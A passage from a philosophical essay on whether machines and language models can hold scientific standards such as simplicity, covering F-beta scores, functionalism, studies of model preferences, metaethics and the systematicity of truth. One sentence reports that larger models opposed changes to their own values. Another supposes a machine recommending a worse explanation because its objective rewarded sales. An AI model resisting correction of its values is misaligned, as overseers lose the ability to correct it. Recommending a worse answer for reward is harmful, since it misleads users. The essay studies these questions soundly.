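*F*β = (1 + β²) × found / ((1 + β²) × found + β² × missed + false alarms)

A missed tumour therefore counts β² times as much as a false alarm. Suppose that two systems examine the same scans, 100 of which show tumours:

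| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found | 90 | 70 |
| Tumours missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 60 | 10 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.875 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Score with β = 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Score with β = 1 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Score with β = 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

B scores higher when a miss and a false alarm count equally, but A scores higher when a miss counts four times as much. The ranking reverses when β is about 1.28. More scans cannot determine the right value, because β depends on how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to frighten a healthy patient and order more tests. Rudner made the same point about how much evidence to demand before declaring a drug safe.

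A program could choose β itself, perhaps by finding the value that saves the most years of life. But somebody would still have to choose years of life as the objective and decide how to count a patient's fear, so the regress of standards would return.

A tool can change which standards scientists favour without holding any itself. Ratti, who does not claim that people have complete control, gives an example from cancer research. Biologists there traditionally want to know the mechanism by which a tumour develops. Machine-learning models can sort tumours into types very well, but they are too complex for biologists to turn into mechanistic explanations. Biologists who rely on these models tend to put prediction and classification ahead of such explanations.

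His argument shows where the values of current systems come from, but not that a system could never make them its own. He measures human control by whether a system responds to scientists' standards and whether scientists can trace how it works. If a system chose what to value, and scientists could neither influence nor trace the choice, that would be evidence against his conclusion. But a loss of control would not prove that the system was committed to anything, because a faulty program can also be impossible to control or understand.

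### People did not invent their standards either

People also get their standards from outside themselves. Evolution gave them an interest in causes, and they learn much of the rest from teachers, colleagues and textbooks. Hardly any astronomers invented the standards of accuracy they hold, so a standard can belong to someone who didn't invent it.

A better test is what someone can do with a standard after acquiring it. An astronomer can ask why accuracy matters, defend it against a sponsor who wants a more flattering theory, and reject a particular way of measuring it. Deutsch can accept this, because he compares creating an AGI to raising a child. He doesn't object to teaching a child chess, but thinks it would be immoral to raise a child who could do nothing else.

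*Functionalists* go further. They define a mental state by what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. Pain, for instance, is whatever state results from injury and leads a creature to protect itself, complain and avoid the same thing in future. On this view, a machine values simplicity, whatever it is made of, if it has an internal state that reliably leads it to prefer simpler explanations, to notice needless details in its own work, and to change its measure of simplicity when it learns that the measure is faulty.

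Such a preference has to be stable but also respond to reasons. If a machine stops measuring simplicity by word count because someone points out how well "Demeter is sad" scores, it is responding to a reason. If it abandons simplicity because the user says he likes stories with many gods, it is only following the user.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to functionalist claims about the intelligence of language models. Engineers build these models to produce language that people take as a sign of thought, so he considers it circular to test the models by looking for the same signs. The objection also applies to standards. People have written a great deal about loving truth, and a model trained on that writing could repeat it without caring about truth.

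Salvaggio describes functionalism as the view that anything that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. That view is closer to behaviourism. A functionalist can ask what produces the behaviour and reject a machine whose talk of truth is unconnected to how it selects explanations. Researchers could look inside the machine for a state that represents needless assumptions, suppress it and see whether the machine's preference for simpler explanations disappears. This result would be harder to fake than a stated preference for simplicity, because training did not reward the machine for having a state that researchers could find.

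Haugeland and Smith might still say that something is missing. If caring means having a feeling, facts about cause and effect may never settle whether a machine cares. If caring means giving up rewards, correcting mistakes and accepting the consequences, a functionalist can agree that it is necessary and explain how to test for it.

### Do language models have stable preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) looked for coherent preferences in language models. They gave models many pairs of possible outcomes, described in words, and asked which outcome in each pair they preferred. They then tried to explain the choices by assigning each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much the model values it.

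A model's answers vary, so they used a formula that allows for chance. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is a function that converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If A and B have the same average, the probability is 0.5.

Suppose a model chooses A over B 69 per cent of the time and B over C 79 per cent of the time. If every σ² is 0.5, these figures correspond to utility differences of 0.5 and 0.8. The difference between A and C should then be 1.3, so the model should choose A over C about 90 per cent of the time. If it usually chooses C, no set of utilities fits well. A model whose preferences were random would fail many tests of this kind.

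Mazeika and colleagues found that current models' preferences were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. They also reported that larger models were more opposed to changes in their own values, which looks a little like commitment. But the models were answering questions about possible futures, and a model loses nothing by giving an answer. The researchers also retrained a model so that its preferences moved towards those of a simulated assembly of citizens.

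Other researchers have found much less stability. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger and colleagues (2024) showed that language models responded differently to political statements when they could reply freely instead of choosing from a list, and that rewording the question also changed their answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' apparent cultural preferences varied greatly with the format of the questions.

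These results can be compatible with coherent utilities, because averages can hide instability. Suppose a model always chooses A when A comes first, and chooses it 40 per cent of the time when B comes first. A researcher who asks in both orders and averages the answers will find that the model chooses A 70 per cent of the time. This looks like a moderate preference for A, although the order of the options has a large effect on each answer. People are also sensitive to wording and order, so some instability does not show that a model has no preferences, but it does make them harder to identify.

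Coherence is also much easier to achieve than commitment. A program that ranks explanations by word count has perfectly coherent preferences. If it ranks A above B and B above C, it always ranks A above C, and the order in which they are presented has no effect. But the program could never identify a fault in using word count as its standard.

None of these studies tested preferences about explanations. A useful experiment would first measure how a model trades accuracy against simplicity, then have users try to change that balance. Some users would give good reasons, such as evidence that the simpler theories in a field usually fail. Others would offer praise, repeat themselves or claim to be important. A model that holds a standard should change its balance more in response to good reasons than to these other tactics. It should also keep to the standard during a long research project, even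 when nobody mentions it and a shortcut would save work.

### What kind of thing is a standard?

How a machine could come to hold a standard depends on what makes a standard right, if anything does. *Metaethics*, a branch of philosophy, studies what value judgements mean and whether anything makes them true. Philosophers developed its answers mostly for moral claims such as "cruelty is wrong", but similar answers are possible for "simplicity is a merit in a theory".

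| View | What "simplicity is a merit" amounts to | What a machine would need to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental view | Preferring simple theories helps people to reach the truth | Evidence about which theories succeeded |
| Realism about value | A fact about value that does not depend on anyone's attitudes | A way of finding out such facts |
| Constructivism | A rule that follows from the aims of anyone who is inquiring | The aims of an inquirer |
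| Expressivism | An expression of the speaker's approval or commitment | Attitudes to express |
| Error theory | A claim to a fact about value that does not exist | Nothing, because there is nothing to discover |

Norton's position is close to the instrumental view. If simplicity counts only because it has guided scientists well in some fields, a machine with good historical records might discover where simplicity helps and where it misleads. It might even do this better than people, who remember the simple theories that succeeded and forget many that failed. But the machine could not learn from the records that truth is worth having. It would need to aim at truth already, or find some reason to do so.

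Realists about value think there could be facts about which standards are good. Deutsch writes that our conception of good needs continual improvement, which makes most sense if people can be wrong about what is good. A machine could then be wrong about it too, and could improve by criticising its mistakes. If realism is true, such facts can be discovered, but not easily, because no instrument detects the value of truth.

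A machine could discover a standard without holding it. A forger may know what makes a painting genuine and use that knowledge to deceive buyers. Likewise, a machine could identify the best explanation but recommend a worse one because its objective rewarded sales.

Expressivists hold that a speaker must have an attitude for a value judgement to express. Allan Gibbard, for example, argued in 1990 that calling something rational expresses the speaker's acceptance of norms that permit it. An actor who plays Galileo can say that the Earth moves without believing it. If a language model has no attitudes, its statement that the tilt of the Earth's axis is the better explanation of the seasons resembles the actor's line. The statement may be useful and correct about the seasons, but it doesn't express approval of the explanation.

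Haugeland's objection is therefore most damaging if expressivism is right, because a machine to which nothing matters could not make a sincere value judgement. If standards are instead facts about what leads to truth, the same machine could judge correctly and lack only commitment. An expressivist who is also a functionalist would look for attitudes in the stable, reason-responsive preferences that the earlier tests try to detect, but would still need those tests to find out whether a machine has them.

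### Can a model work out what it has not learned?

Even if there are truths about how to weigh standards, they may be unusually hard to learn. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) discusses an optimistic remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that true things form a connected web and lies do not fit into it. A language model might use these connections to fill gaps and correct errors in its training text.

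Queloz calls truths *systematic* if they are consistent, meaning that they do not contradict one another, and coherent, meaning that they support one another. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which a three-by-three grid contains a single x. We know that the x is not in the top row, the bottom row, the middle column or the right-hand square of the middle row. We can work out that it is not in the right-hand column either, because it must be in the middle row, and the right-hand square of that row is empty.

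The same connections can expose lies. A detective may believe several witnesses who have agreed on a false story, but eventually some part of it will probably conflict with a fact the detective has established. The detective can then doubt everything else those witnesses said. A model with enough reliable information might correct false statements in its training data in a similar way.

Queloz argues that this help is largely missing in *normative* domains, which concern values and what people ought to do. He draws on *value pluralists*, who hold that there are several basic values, which need not fit into one harmonious system. A doctor may have to choose between telling a patient something out of honesty and leaving it unsaid out of kindness. The doctor can know that both values matter without knowing which should give way. Where truths are not systematic, a model cannot rely on the rest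 of what it knows to fill gaps in its knowledge.

Kuhn's problem has the same structure. A model cannot derive how to weigh accuracy against simplicity from the mere fact that both are merits. Two scientists who weigh them in opposite ways can each have consistent beliefs, so the detective's method would not show that either is wrong.

Giving a model more scientists' opinions might not help either. Queloz mentions that when GPT-3.5 continued the words "the best type of pet is a", it gave "dog" a probability of about 59 per cent and "cat" about 19 per cent. Those figures reflect how people write about pets and don't establish that dogs are better. A model could likewise learn that physicists usually praise simple theories without learning whether they praise them too much.

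If Norton is right, Queloz's difficulty is smaller for explanations than for ethics, because a model could look in a field's record for how much weight simplicity should have there. The difficulty remains where a choice depends on what people want from an explanation. A chemist may care more about why metals resemble one another than about why burning makes them heavier, and a record of successful theories may not settle which interest is better.

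Queloz concludes that the less systematic these truths are, the less people can leave their practical decisions to language models, because people have to exercise more agency of their own. That follows if people alone can commit to one value over another when reasoning does not decide between them. A machine that could make such a commitment, and keep to it until it had a good reason to change, might share in making these decisions. Its choice would still be one of several reasonable ones, so a chemist with different interests would not be obliged to accept it.
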